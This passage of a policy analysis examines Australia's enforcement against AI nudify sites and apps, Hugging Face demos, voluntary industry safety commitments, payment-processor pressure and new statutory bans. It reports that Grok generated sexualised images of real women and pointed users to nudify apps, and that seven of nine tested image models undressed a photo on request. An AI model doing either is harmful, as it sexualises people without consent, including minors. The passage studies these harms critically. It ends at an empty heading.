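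Traffic estimates depend heavily on which sites are counted. The ten busiest sites on the institute's list drew 161 million visits in three months, or about 54 million a month, while the ten that Indicator tracks drew a little over 10 million in October 2025. The market is very unlikely to have grown fivefold in a few months, so most of the gap must come from which sites each list includes. Graphika's 2023 count of 24 million visitors covered only 34 providers, so comparing it with the 40.1 million doesn't reliably show that the audience has grown by two-thirds.

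The Australian total can be estimated very roughly from the British figures. About 3.1 million of the 161 million visits appeared to come from the United Kingdom, or roughly a million a month. Australia has about 40% of Britain's population, so at the British rate Australians would make some 400,000 visits a month to those ten sites. If that is roughly right, traffic to the British company's services was equivalent to a quarter of that total before they withdrew. Nobody has checked whether Australians are as interested as Britons or can open the same sites, and the estimate depends on both.

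Britain also requires age checks for online pornography, but these sites mostly ignore the rule. On 1 April 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could open 163 of the 181 sites from the United Kingdom. Only two verified that users were adults, 61 asked them to click a button saying so, and 100 did not ask. By comparison, getting eight of the most used services to leave or change is an achievement for eSafety, but the British results suggest that Australians may still have many alternatives.

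### Apps

App stores are the only part of the market where access seems to have fallen, at least for a while. In early 2026, Apple and Google removed dozens of apps that the Tech Transparency Project had found. *Dangerous by Design* describes how the group then tested what was left. It set up new accounts on an iPhone and an Android phone, searched for seven terms such as "nudify" and "face swap", and downloaded the first ten results for each. It tried the free features on AI-generated photos of clothed women.

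The searches produced 46 different apps in Apple's store and 49 in Google's. Of these, 18 in Apple's store and 20 in Google's, about 40% in each, could show the woman nude or scantily dressed. Both stores also ran advertisements for such apps and suggested search terms that led to more of them. Across the investigation, 31 of the apps had age ratings that made them available to minors. After seeing the results, Apple removed another 15 apps and Google another seven.

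Some developers had changed their products instead of leaving. Two apps that had made topless images in January would now only put the woman in a bikini. The group still counted these apps, and the difference may matter little to someone whose photo a classmate has altered this way. The apps in the second audit had 483 million downloads, fewer than those in the first. That doesn't show a trend, because downloads are lifetime totals and the two audits covered different sets of apps.

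The Institute for Strategic Dialogue repeated the searches. In March 2026 it still found nudify apps easily in both stores, but by June the same terms no longer brought them up. Press exposure is a simpler explanation for this than the Australian codes, because the removals followed each audit and eSafety announced its own inquiry into the stores only at the end of June, after the apps had dropped out of the results. The codes may still have helped, since the app store code had been in force since 2023 and eSafety had written to both companies about OmeTV.

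### What Hugging Face's demos could still do

Counts of nudify websites also leave out general AI platforms that can do the same thing. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a study for the research group AI Forensics, covers Hugging Face's "Spaces", free demos that let anyone run a model in the browser without installing it. Bouchaud and Semenzin did the research in the summer of 2026, more than six months after eSafety announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms.

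On 25 June the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generation, up to 100 of each, and had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% had a check on the output, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. The underlying models might still have refused such requests, so the researchers then tested the models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces. They gave each one an AI-generated picture of a woman and asked for the same pose and face, but topless. Seven of the nine models complied. The researchers used one plain prompt and did not try to trick the models.

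To find out what people ask for, Bouchaud and Semenzin set up image-editing Spaces that recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. An AI model sorted the requests, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. They found that 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were attempts to undress or sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women. About 50 of the sexual requests, or 6.7%, targeted a minor. Recognisable people made up only 3.6%, although the researchers could not tell how many of the others were real.

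They regard 73% as a lower bound because nothing about their Spaces advertised nudity, but this is doubtful. The figure measures requests rather than people, and someone whose request fails may reword it and try again, so a few persistent users could account for many of the requests.

These results don't necessarily show a breach of Australia's rules, because a host's duties under the 2024 Standard don't cover topless pictures of adults. Hugging Face's own policy forbids sexual content made without consent, but the Standard doesn't require the company to enforce that part of its policy.

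The requests about minors come closer to a breach, because hosts have a general duty to deter attempts to make such material. The experiment can't settle whether Hugging Face meets that duty. The researchers stored no locations, so nobody knows whether any of the requests came from Australia, and their Spaces were not designed to produce pictures. It would still be worth asking Hugging Face what it does about such requests if the demos don't check for them.

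An Australian who lost access to a nudify site in November 2025 could use a free demo instead the following summer, and counts of visits to nudify sites would not have included that use.

### What switching does to the numbers

The effect on total use depends on the share of users who switch to other tools, which is unknown. If services with 100,000 Australian visits a month withdraw and a share *s* of those visits moves to other tools, total use falls by 100,000 × (1 − *s*) visits a month.

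Now suppose the services return with age checks. To see the effect we need some further assumptions, and all of these are invented:

- 20,000 of the original visits came from people under 18, and the age checks stop nine in ten of them
- the other 80,000 came from adults, a quarter of whom stay away because they don't want to prove their age

The reopened services then lose 18,000 visits by minors and 20,000 by adults, 38,000 in all. If the same share *s* of each group's lost visits moves to other services, the net fall is 38,000 × (1 − *s*).

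| Share that switches | Net fall while the services are closed | Net fall after they return | Part of that fall among under-18s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70,000 | 26,600 | 12,600 |
| 60% | 40,000 | 15,200 | 7,200 |
| 90% | 10,000 | 3,800 | 1,800 |

In all three rows, an announcement would report that services with 100,000 visits a month had withdrawn. In the middle row, if the services stay closed for six months and then reopen, the average fall over the year is 27,600 visits a month.

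On these assumptions, the return cancels 62% of the reduction, whatever share switches. Almost all of that loss is among adult users. Their reduction shrinks by three quarters, while the reduction among minors shrinks by only a tenth because the checks keep most minors out. Adult users are the ones with photos of colleagues and former partners, so reopening with age checks is a fairly good outcome for girls whose classmates use these sites but a poor one for adult women.

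Minors and adults probably switch at different rates, and eSafety's case depends on that difference. If only 30% of the minors' visits move elsewhere but 90% of the adults' do, total use falls by 22,000 visits while the services are closed and by 14,600 after they return. Minors account for 12,600 of those 14,600 visits. The result also depends on how well the checks work. If half of the minors get past them, for example by borrowing an older brother's account, minors' visits fall by 7,000 instead of 12,600.

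### Who gives up and who finds another tool

eSafety accepts that age checks are no "silver bullet". Its case for adding friction depends on casual users, especially students, giving up when a familiar site stops working.

The Grok case gives some support to the idea that people stop asking a tool that no longer does what they want. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found more than 428,000 posts on X between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most date from the end of December to 11 January. After xAI added safeguards on 14 January, the number dropped to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, although the story had also left the news by then. Nobody knows how many of these users went to another service. *(Don't) Look at This Photograph* (Patane, 2026), a study for Graphika, found X users asking Grok which app had made an altered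 picture, and Grok gave them names and links. One user replied to a British government post about banning nudify services by asking Grok which sites the ban would affect.

Someone who wants a single nudified picture of a classmate can easily get one. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that nudify services typically give away one to five images to attract customers, so a student could use the free images on one site and then move to the next. It also found articles and websites linking to the tools among the top results of every search engine it examined. Users could sign in with an existing Google account, without registering separately, on 53 of the 85 sites in Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*.

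Just over half of visits to the ten busiest nudify sites were direct, meaning that the user typed the address, had a bookmark or followed a link that the traffic firm couldn't trace. Unpaid search results brought 25% of visits, and links on other websites brought 16%. Direct visitors are probably mostly regular users. If a block takes away the address they know, search is the obvious way to find a replacement. This is a good reason for eSafety to put more effort into search engines than into a ninth or tenth nudify site.

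Operators also put effort into promoting their services. Patane documented a network of about 45,000 probably automated accounts on X that posted more than 74,000 advertisements for one service between April 2025 and February 2026. On Facebook, 20 pages advertised ten web addresses with slightly different spellings, all leading to sites of the same design. Someone had also planted promotional PDF files on dozens of government and university websites, including the University of Wollongong's in Australia, presumably because search engines rank such sites highly.

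Many of the competing sites belong to the same people. When the Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined 28 high-traffic sites in detail, it found at least 12 groups of web addresses whose sites used the same icon file, and others that shared a server or a contact email. Common ownership can help eSafety, whose direction to the Argentina-based provider took three services offline at once, but it can also let an operator with several addresses leave Australia under one name and stay under another.

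Regulators can do least about people running a model at home. This matters for the school cases even though it takes some technical skill, because people without the skill can ask someone else to make the images. On the message board 4chan, the institute watched users post photos of women and ask others to undress them, and people with the right software did so. Some of these people, whom other users called "wizards", said they did it for the recognition. Making a request is free and requires neither a nudify service nor any software.

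eSafety's argument is probably right about some students and wrong about most determined adults. Its weak point is coverage. A hurdle only stops a casual user if the next site has one too, and if Australia resembles Britain, well over a hundred sites have none. eSafety has dealt with the most used services, which is the sensible place to begin, but whether the students who lost them gave up or ran another search is exactly what its figures don't show.

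### What the complaints show

The Commissioner expected the British company's withdrawal to have a tangible impact on the number of victims, according to The Nightly's *'Nudifying' AI deepfake tools used by students blocked*. So far, complaints have risen. eSafety counted 55 reports of digitally altered intimate images in the first part of the 2025–26 financial year, up from 25 in the same part of the year before, according to its January 2026 brief. They were a small part of the 3,843 reports of image-based abuse, a category in which sexual extortion is the largest problem.

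Delaney obtained a later count of 139 valid complaints for the whole of that financial year. If both figures cover the same kind of image, at least 84 of the 139 arrived after the period the brief covers, so complaints came in faster after the British services had withdrawn than before. The Grok affair in January and the return of the British services by May may each explain some of that increase.

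Incidents in schools don't seem to have become rarer either. In *Deepfake images app risks 'harm on steroids'*, published in October 2025, Scott and Bita quoted the Commissioner as saying they happened at least once a week. A year later, The Queenslander reported that eSafety had helped introduce a reporting system in schools in response to a rise in incidents.

Reports can rise while access falls, so none of this proves that enforcement failed. In June 2025 the Commissioner wrote to education ministers about schools that were not reporting such cases, and eSafety published a step-by-step guide for dealing with them. If a reporting system in schools works, it will produce more reports. In a hypothetical example, if incidents fell from 3,000 to 2,000 a year while the share reported rose from 1% to 3%, reports would double from 30 to 60.

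A fall in complaints might also mean only that schools had gone back to handling cases quietly, since eSafety already suspected that it was hearing about only some of them. The Grok affair suggests how few cases lead to complaints. Between 2 and 6 January 2026, when users around the world posted most of their requests to undress women, eSafety received three image-based abuse complaints about Grok.

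### A study that could answer the question

Researchers could settle much of this by comparing total monthly visits from Australia with those from a similar country, using data that mostly exist already. They would need a list of all known nudify sites and apps, updated monthly so that renamed sites don't drop out. The institute's 181 sites would be a reasonable start. They should report pure nudify services and general editing tools separately, because the size of the market depends heavily on which are counted.

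New Zealand is an obvious candidate for the comparison, as long as no regulator there was taking similar action at the time. Events that affected both countries, such as the Grok affair or the removal of apps from the big stores, would then largely cancel out. If Australian visits fell by 25% while New Zealand's rose by 10%, the estimated effect of Australian enforcement would be a 32% fall, because 0.75 ÷ 1.10 is about 0.68.

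The withdrawals and returns happened at different times, so the study can test for the same effect more than once. If nearly everyone switches at once, total visits should hardly change when a service closes. A dip that disappears within weeks would mean that users needed a little time to find a replacement. If eSafety is right about casual users, the total should stay down until the service reopens, and possibly afterwards. The researchers need to know which services closed and when. They could ask eSafety or try the sites from an Australian connection, as the institute did from Britain.

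Traffic data miss VPNs, Telegram bots and models that people run at home, so the study also needs a direct test of access. Every month in both countries, a tester with a new phone and a synthetic photo of an adult would start from a search engine or app store, try to get a fake nude, and record how long it took, what it cost and whether they had to prove their age. The new Australian law may help, since the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) lists data access schemes and "sock puppet identities", presumably fake accounts for testing services, among the bill's provisions on research.

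The best way to count victims is probably an anonymous survey that asks students in both countries the same questions each year. It would ask whether anyone had made such an image of them, whether they had made one themselves, and which tool they had used. The answers would not depend on whether a school had decided to call eSafety. Researchers can still reconstruct the traffic for 2025 and 2026 from past estimates, but a survey that starts now has no baseline from before the first withdrawals, except for what students remember.

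## Voluntary commitments by AI companies and hosts

Eight months before the 2024 Standard took effect, a group of AI companies promised to keep their products from producing images of child abuse. That September, some of them and a few others made a promise that also covered images of adults. The value of voluntary commitments depends on whether companies keep them without the threat of a fine, and whether the companies behind abusive tools make any.

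### The two sets of promises

Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children, organised the Safety by Design principles with All Tech Is Human, which promotes responsible technology. The other set of commitments came from the Biden administration.

| | Safety by Design principles | White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Date | April 2024 | September 2024 |
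| Signatories | Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI, then Invoke in July | Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Common Crawl, Microsoft and OpenAI |
| People protected | Children | Adults and children |
| Main promises | Clean training data, test models, host models responsibly, remove nudify tools | Source training data responsibly, test models, remove nude images from training data |
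| Reporting | Regular public progress reports | None in the announcement |

According to Thorn (2024), Hugging Face helped write the paper that sets out the Safety by Design principles but did not commit to them. The list of signatories that Thorn (2024) updated in July also lacks xAI and Midjourney, a popular image generator.

The principles cover every stage of a model's life. Developers promise to remove abuse material from their training data and to address the risk of training on pictures of children alongside adult sexual content, because a model that has learned both can combine them. They also promise to test whether their models can produce abuse images. Hosts promise to minimise the number of abusive models they carry, and search engines and platforms promise to remove services that nudify images of children.

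On paper, the principles go further than Australian law. They cover model developers, whom eSafety largely spared, and the detailed measures that accompany them include checks by hosts before a model is published, which the 2024 Standard does not expressly require. But the wording leaves companies room to do less, as Meta (2024) signed up to principles "to be applied as appropriate".

In the White House (2024) announcement, the promise to remove nude images from training data applies only "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model". Common Crawl, which supplies web data to AI developers, promised only to source and safeguard its data responsibly. The announcement also listed steps by companies that don't mainly build models. Cash App and Square were curbing payments to companies that produce or publish image-based sexual abuse, and GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, had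 prohibited tools designed to make intimate images without consent. Google and Meta appeared only in this part of the announcement, and Stability AI, Civitai and Hugging Face did not appear at all.

### What the signatories reported

Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended that signatories report progress every three months. According to Portnoff's *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*, only the three smallest, Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic, agreed to do so. The other eight agreed to report annually. In October 2024, Civitai and Metaphysic both reported no additional progress since July, citing other priorities (Thorn, 2025). Thorn has since moved all signatories to annual reports.

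The first annual report is Portnoff and Simpson (2025), in *Safety by Design*. It covers the year to April 2025 and consists of the companies' own accounts, which Thorn did not check. Companies could choose whether to let Thorn compare their actions with their promises. On hosting, the report contains that comparison for Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral, but not for Google, Meta or OpenAI. The smaller companies can therefore appear to have more left to do simply because they agreed to more scrutiny.

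Civitai is the signatory that matters most for abusive images, because its main business is hosting image models made by its users. It reported removing 282 models capable of producing sexual images of children, 15 of which returned with safeguards. It also reported blocking 380 attempts to upload models optimised for that purpose and removing 19 nudifying services. But it still did not test new models before publishing them, had not reviewed the ones it already hosted, and had no consistent process for finding nudify tools. Thorn had listed much the same gaps in July 2024. Civitai blamed the lack of automated testing technology and a shortage of hardware.

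The 282 models must be a small part of the problem, because Portnoff and Simpson treat Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image model, and the models derived from it as capable of producing child abuse images, and Civitai had added safeguards to only one series of them. Civitai's figures for blocked uploads also look inconsistent. In October 2024 Thorn reported that Civitai had prevented more than 400 uploads of models optimised for abuse, yet the later total, counted from the date Civitai signed, was 380. The two counts may cover different periods, but nobody outside the company can tell.

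Invoke, which offers an image generator both as an online service and as free software, reported no attempts to upload a model on Thorn's list of known abusive models. This report covers only the online service, since Invoke can't see what people do with the free software. Someone who wants to use an abusive model would presumably choose the free software.

Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a summary of the year, reports hundreds of thousands of blocked attempts to generate harmful content and hundreds of removed models. These are real gains, although the count of blocked attempts doesn't include the ones that succeeded. Thorn also called hosting and search "untapped chokepoints", because model hosts were not consistently checking uploads and search engines were not consistently removing nudify tools from results. Google and Microsoft had promised to remove services that nudify children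 from their search results, but the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that links to such tools still ranked high in 2026.

### Studies that checked the promises

Nobody seems to have scored every signatory of either set of image promises. The most careful scoring study is about AI safety in general. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed 16 companies on eight promises that the White House first secured in 2023. They turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for the answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored each company independently, agreed on about 76% of the answers, and settled the rest by discussion. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

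A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company could keep a promise without publicising it and still score badly. High scores can also mislead. The average for marking AI-generated media was 92%, but many companies earned full marks because they make no image or audio models. The eight that do averaged 84%. Meta earned its point for protecting children by working with Thorn and an American child-protection centre under another voluntary scheme, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

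More recent assessments of AI safety in general are harsher. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in July 2026, and the best, Anthropic, got a C+. xAI and Mistral both got an F on current harms, a category that covers more than abusive images. Of the two, only Mistral had signed Thorn's principles. The full version, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), called the stated commitments of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported, based on the index, that the largest companies had weakened key promises. The institute campaigns for stricter rules on AI, and its grades involve a good deal of judgement, but the promises it describes were easy to weaken because nobody could enforce them.

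In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) studied a Civitai feature that let users offer payment for images or models they wanted. They collected 4,847 requests from October 2023 to January 2025, sorted them using the site's ratings and a language model, and checked the suspected deepfakes by hand. They confirmed 323 requests for images or models of real people, disproportionately famous women. In 24 of these, Civitai had given a sample picture a rating it uses for partial nudity or worse.

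Civitai's rules prohibited sexual deepfakes, and Civitai was a Thorn signatory for the last nine months of the study. The Thorn principles protect children, so the requests were not in themselves a breach of them. There were probably more than 24 sexual requests, because the language model could not examine the explicit pictures and relied on titles and descriptions.

Civitai's rules on models were looser still. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) reports that a user could upload a model of a real person as long as the pictures advertising it were not sexually explicit. Someone could then use the model to make explicit pictures on their own computer. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 items on Civitai and found that 33,804 of them, about 15%, were add-on models built to copy a real person's appearance.

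### Who signs and who does not

No company on either list sells a nudify service, and a nudify operator would have to close its business to keep the promise. In the chain of technologies that Ding and colleagues mapped, the signatories work in the parts where companies have customers, investors and reputations to protect.

Companies decide for themselves whether to sign voluntary commitments, and signing is easiest for those that already do most of what the promises require. Metaphysic makes video effects for film studios, using footage the studios supply, with the consent of the people in it. Anthropic reported that it had released no model that produces images, video or audio during the year. Both could keep most of their promises about images without changing much. Because of this selection effect, comparing signatories with other companies would make the promises look more effective than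 they are.

The scores for the 2023 White House promises fit this explanation. The seven companies that signed in the first round averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang, Huang and their co-authors doubt that extra time explains the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months, and suspect that the early signatories' existing practices already matched the promises better. King and Lenox's study of the chemical industry is a reason not to assume that members of a voluntary code do better than outsiders.

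Companies also choose which promises to make, and a company can do reasonably well on a general safety promise while running a tool that undresses people in images. xAI signed the general commitments on advanced AI safety that governments secured at a summit in Seoul in 2024. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2025) recorded that xAI had published its safety framework and put most of it into practice. Weeks later Grok was producing thousands of sexualised images of real people. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes another general pledge that xAI signed in September 2026.

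Some companies are only partly inside a scheme. The video-generation company Runway says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026) that its approach closely aligns with Thorn's principles, but it is not on the list of signatories, so it has not agreed to report. Mistral is on the list but gets its image generation from Black Forest Labs, which is not. A year after signing, Mistral had not confirmed what Black Forest Labs does to prevent abuse images.

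Civitai is an exception because it signed despite having plenty of abusive material, so selection doesn't explain its record. But payment companies brought about the change that most affected models of real people, a year after Civitai signed.

### Pressure from payment companies and platforms

Payment companies, app stores and advertising networks can cut off a tool whether or not its operator has made any commitments. In April 2025 Civitai banned several kinds of extreme sexual content and stopped users from earning money on content showing real people, under pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that the site would still lose card payments from 23 May, so users could no longer buy its currency or start memberships by card.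 Civitai then banned models of real people altogether, citing payment companies and new laws in America and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

Tensor.Art, a competitor, also came under pressure and temporarily restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

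In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight model hosts and found 23,947 image models whose descriptions advertise something that the hosts' own policies prohibit or restrict. On 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules, large numbers of these models appeared on CivArchive, a site with no content policy that links to copies stored elsewhere. About 41% of the models were available on more than one host, and 12% were still accessible after their original host had banned them. These figures cover much more than abuse, because the prohibited uses include copyright infringement and ordinary pornography.

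Models of real people seem to have become harder to find. Wang, Xu and Lin found 935 across all eight hosts in data that ran to May 2026, compared with 33,804 on Civitai alone before the ban. Most of that drop could be due to the method, since keyword searches miss models with disguised names. Users moved about 5,000 models, roughly 15% of the earlier total, to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Others will have stayed on people's computers or moved to private channels. The ban probably made the models harder for newcomers to get but had little effect on people who already had them. No study has measured whether people made fewer abusive images after the ban.

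Meta's action against advertisers is harder to judge. Its rules prohibit advertisements for nudify apps, and it told Thorn that automated tools check an advertisement and the page it leads to, usually within 24 hours. Meta has also begun to share information about nudify apps with other technology companies, and in June 2025 it announced a lawsuit in Hong Kong to stop the company behind CrushAI, a nudify app, from advertising on Meta's platforms. Meta's entry on harmful tools in the Thorn report doesn't include the number of rejected advertisements. Meta does say there that offenders create new web addresses when it blocks the old ones, which fits the nearly identical addresses that Graphika found in Facebook advertising. Without a count from before and after, it is unclear whether Meta reduced the traffic.

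Public criticism can have a similar effect on a company with a reputation to protect. In January 2026 xAI announced that it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Requests fell steeply afterwards. But reporters later found sexualised fakes of famous women on Grok's own website, which disappeared after they asked about them, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

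Private pressure has drawbacks beyond the lack of a hearing. Under demands from payment companies, Civitai and Tensor.Art removed lawful pornography along with the deepfakes. Payment companies are also inconsistent. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* found that Stripe was processing payments for sites that produce non-consensual AI pornography while refusing to serve people who work legally in the adult industry.

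### The case for voluntary action

The best argument for voluntary commitments is that companies can agree on them quickly, in technical detail, and for the whole world at once. Each of these claims is partly true.

Companies can sign voluntary commitments quickly. The White House issued a call to action in May 2024 and had its commitments by September, while the 2024 Standard took 32 months from the first request to the day it applied. Carrying out the commitments took much longer than signing them. Civitai still lacked the checks on new models a year after it signed. Mistral was waiting for the final details of the European Union's AI Act before it added child-safety information to its model documentation, so on that point the voluntary scheme was no faster than the law.

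The strongest point of voluntary commitments may be their technical detail. Thorn shares digital fingerprints of models built to produce child abuse images, which lets hosts block a known model before anyone can download it. Civitai has used a small add-on that suppresses particular concepts inside an image model. Neither measure appears in the 2024 Standard, and a regulator would have trouble writing them into a rule that stayed current. However, the fingerprints match only exact copies of known models, and Civitai's add-on works reliably only when the model runs on Civitai's servers.

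Voluntary action has a clear advantage over an Australian code in that it can apply worldwide. When Civitai banned models of real people, the ban applied to everyone, whereas the nudify services that withdrew under pressure from eSafety blocked only Australians. But a worldwide ban by one company leaves every other company free to carry the same models, as CivArchive does.

Some voluntary schemes are now adding outside checks. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six large technology companies agreed in December 2026 to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. The agreement follows from the September accord and covers AI safety in general. Thorn has no comparable arrangement for abusive images, and legal limits on testing for child abuse material make one difficult.

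### What a code adds

An industry code or standard applies to a company whether or not it volunteers. Hugging Face never joined Thorn's principles, but the 2024 Standard still applied to it, and Hugging Face's terms now contain the clause that the Standard requires. xAI made no promise to Thorn either, and eSafety could still open an investigation into Grok. The rules also apply to nudify operators, who would never have signed a voluntary commitment. They may still not comply, but eSafety can then show the breach to gatekeepers, as it did with OmeTV.

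Binding rules also make it possible to penalize a company for doing nothing. Civitai told Thorn in October 2024 that it had been busy with other things, and the only consequence was a mention in a public report. A company that gave eSafety the same answer about a duty in the 2024 Standard would be admitting a breach that carries a penalty.

Backing by a regulator also adds the power to demand information. Thorn had to accept the figures it received and let companies decline a comparison with their promises, whereas eSafety can demand a compliance report from a high impact AI service. Wang, Huang and their co-authors recommended that companies publish evidence the public can verify, and on that point the Australian rules are weaker than Thorn's scheme. Anyone can read that Civitai removed 282 models, but eSafety has published no such figure for Hugging Face. A code could require hosts to publish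 the number of models they removed, the reasons, and how many came back under another name.

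## Statutory bans and Australia's replacement of its codes

Australia's codes and standards could cover nudify services only through rules meant to protect children. A legislature can ban the tool itself, so that nobody has to establish whose photo was used. Several governments turned to such bans in 2026. In November, Australia's Parliament voted to replace its codes with a general statutory duty and gave eSafety a new power over nudify apps and websites.

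### Bans on tools and duties to remove images

Most laws on sexual deepfakes punish the person who makes or shares an image, or require platforms to remove it. Neither approach stops another student from using the website that generated the image. The table compares recent laws against such tools with the main American removal law.

| Law | What it prohibits or requires | Whom it mainly binds | Timing |
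|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Bans AI nudification apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | Companies that supply or use the AI | Applies from 2 December 2026 |
| British criminal offence | Bans creating or supplying nudification tools | Anyone who makes or supplies one | Government announced it in December 2025 |
| Minnesota law | Bans letting users nudify pictures | Whoever controls the website or app | Enacted in May 2026 |
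| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Bans publishing intimate images without consent, and requires removal within 48 hours of a valid request | People who publish images; platforms that host users' posts | Crime since May 2025; removal duty since May 2026 |
| Australia's new notices | Make nudify tools disappear from stores and search results on eSafety's order | App stores and search engines | In force since late 2026 |

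The European Union added its ban on nudification apps to the AI Act, its general law on AI, through an amending law that took effect in July 2026. Unlike the duties in Australia's 2024 Standard, the ban also protects adults. The AI Act reserves its highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, for prohibited practices. National authorities do most of the enforcement. The ban has applied only since 2 December, too recently for anyone to have measured its effect. Researchers could use the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's 181 sites as a baseline and check how many still open from an EU connection.

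Britain chose to use the criminal law, and ministers put the offence into their Crime and Policing Bill, together with one for AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse material. Separately, since early 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to. In principle, that covers both the "wizards" of 4chan and the people who send them photos. But police have to identify a suspect, and an offence of supplying a tool will be hard to enforce against an operator who hides abroad.

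The American federal law deals with images, and it helps a victim who knows where her picture is. The Federal Trade Commission can act against platforms that ignore removal requests, but a nudify site that gives each picture privately to one customer may never have anything to remove. American officials have also used older laws against the tools. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 heavily visited nudify sites in August 2024, relying partly on California's unfair competition law. By mid-2025, ten of the sites had closed or become unavailable in California. Like eSafety's result, this is a count of services, with no figure for total use.

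Australia came close to having its own criminal ban on these tools. In July 2025 the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a private member's bill, the *Criminal Code Amendment (Using Technology to Generate Child Abuse Material) Bill 2025*, to make it an offence to create, train or use tools that facilitate the production of child abuse material (Chaney, 2025). The Nightly's *Deepfake abuse app ban* reported penalties of up to 15 years in prison and an offence of downloading such tools. The bill would have covered people who run models at home, whom no code covers.

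The Commissioner, Inman Grant, had told a Senate hearing on an earlier bill against sexual deepfakes that a power to "de-platform" certain apps would be "welcome", according to iTnews' *eSafety makes pitch for more "technical regulation powers"*. According to eSafety, the government announced in September 2025 that it would legislate a ban on nudify services. Its eventual proposal was somewhat different from a ban.

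### Britain's regulator-written codes

Britain's system falls between Australian co-regulation and a ban. Ofcom itself writes the codes under the Online Safety Act 2023, and industry only comments on the drafts, so Ofcom never has to refuse a code and start again. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, without first ordering it to comply. It can also ask a court to order payment companies, advertisers or internet providers to cut off a service, which eSafety cannot do under the 2021 Act.

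In November 2025 Ofcom used these powers to fine Itai Tech, which ran a nudify service, £50,000 for having no adequate age checks and £5,000 for failing to answer a request for information. The statute itself requires age checks on sites that publish their own pornographic material, and Ofcom explains in guidance which checks are effective, so this was closer to enforcing a statute than a code.

The case resembles eSafety's two directions of 2026. Both regulators acted on the missing age check, which anyone can see, and not on the lack of consent from the woman in the picture, which was the worse wrong. Ofcom imposed a fine, whereas eSafety has not fined any nudify service. The fine probably did not influence the rest of the market, because more than four months later the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found hardly any age verification on the sites it tested from Britain.

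That result should temper expectations of Australia's new law too. Britain already had what Australia's reformers wanted, including a general duty, heavy fines and a regulator that writes its own codes. It still had trouble with nudify sites because they far outnumbered Ofcom's cases.

### How regulators answered the Grok scandal

The sexualised images that Grok produced from late December 2025 gave regulators in many countries the same problem in the same fortnight. Their first formal steps were these:

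| Authority | First formal step | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January 2026 | National powers to restrict online services |
| Ofcom | Opened an investigation into X on 12 January | Online Safety Act 2023 |
| California's attorney general | Opened an investigation into xAI on 14 January and ordered it to stop two days later | State law |
| eSafety | Opened an investigation into xAI in January | 2024 Standard |
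| European Commission | Opened proceedings against X on 26 January | Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms |

xAI announced its main restrictions on 14 January, after the two blocks and Ofcom's move and before the Commission's. No regulator had made a finding by then. The company was also facing bad publicity everywhere and possible trouble with app stores, so the timing can't show which pressure worked. The blocks were certainly the fastest measure to affect users, and Indonesia and Malaysia lifted them within weeks after receiving assurances. Few democracies would want to block a general chatbot used by millions on a few days' evidence, though, and a nudify site is a much easier case.

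Australia's 2024 Standard applies directly to services that generate images, so eSafety could open its investigation into xAI under a rule written for the purpose. Ofcom did not have this advantage. It said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service because of the way the UK Act treats chatbots, and its case concerned X. This is a point in favour of a specific rule over a general law that predates the product, but eSafety has not yet published a finding.

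### The decision to replace the codes

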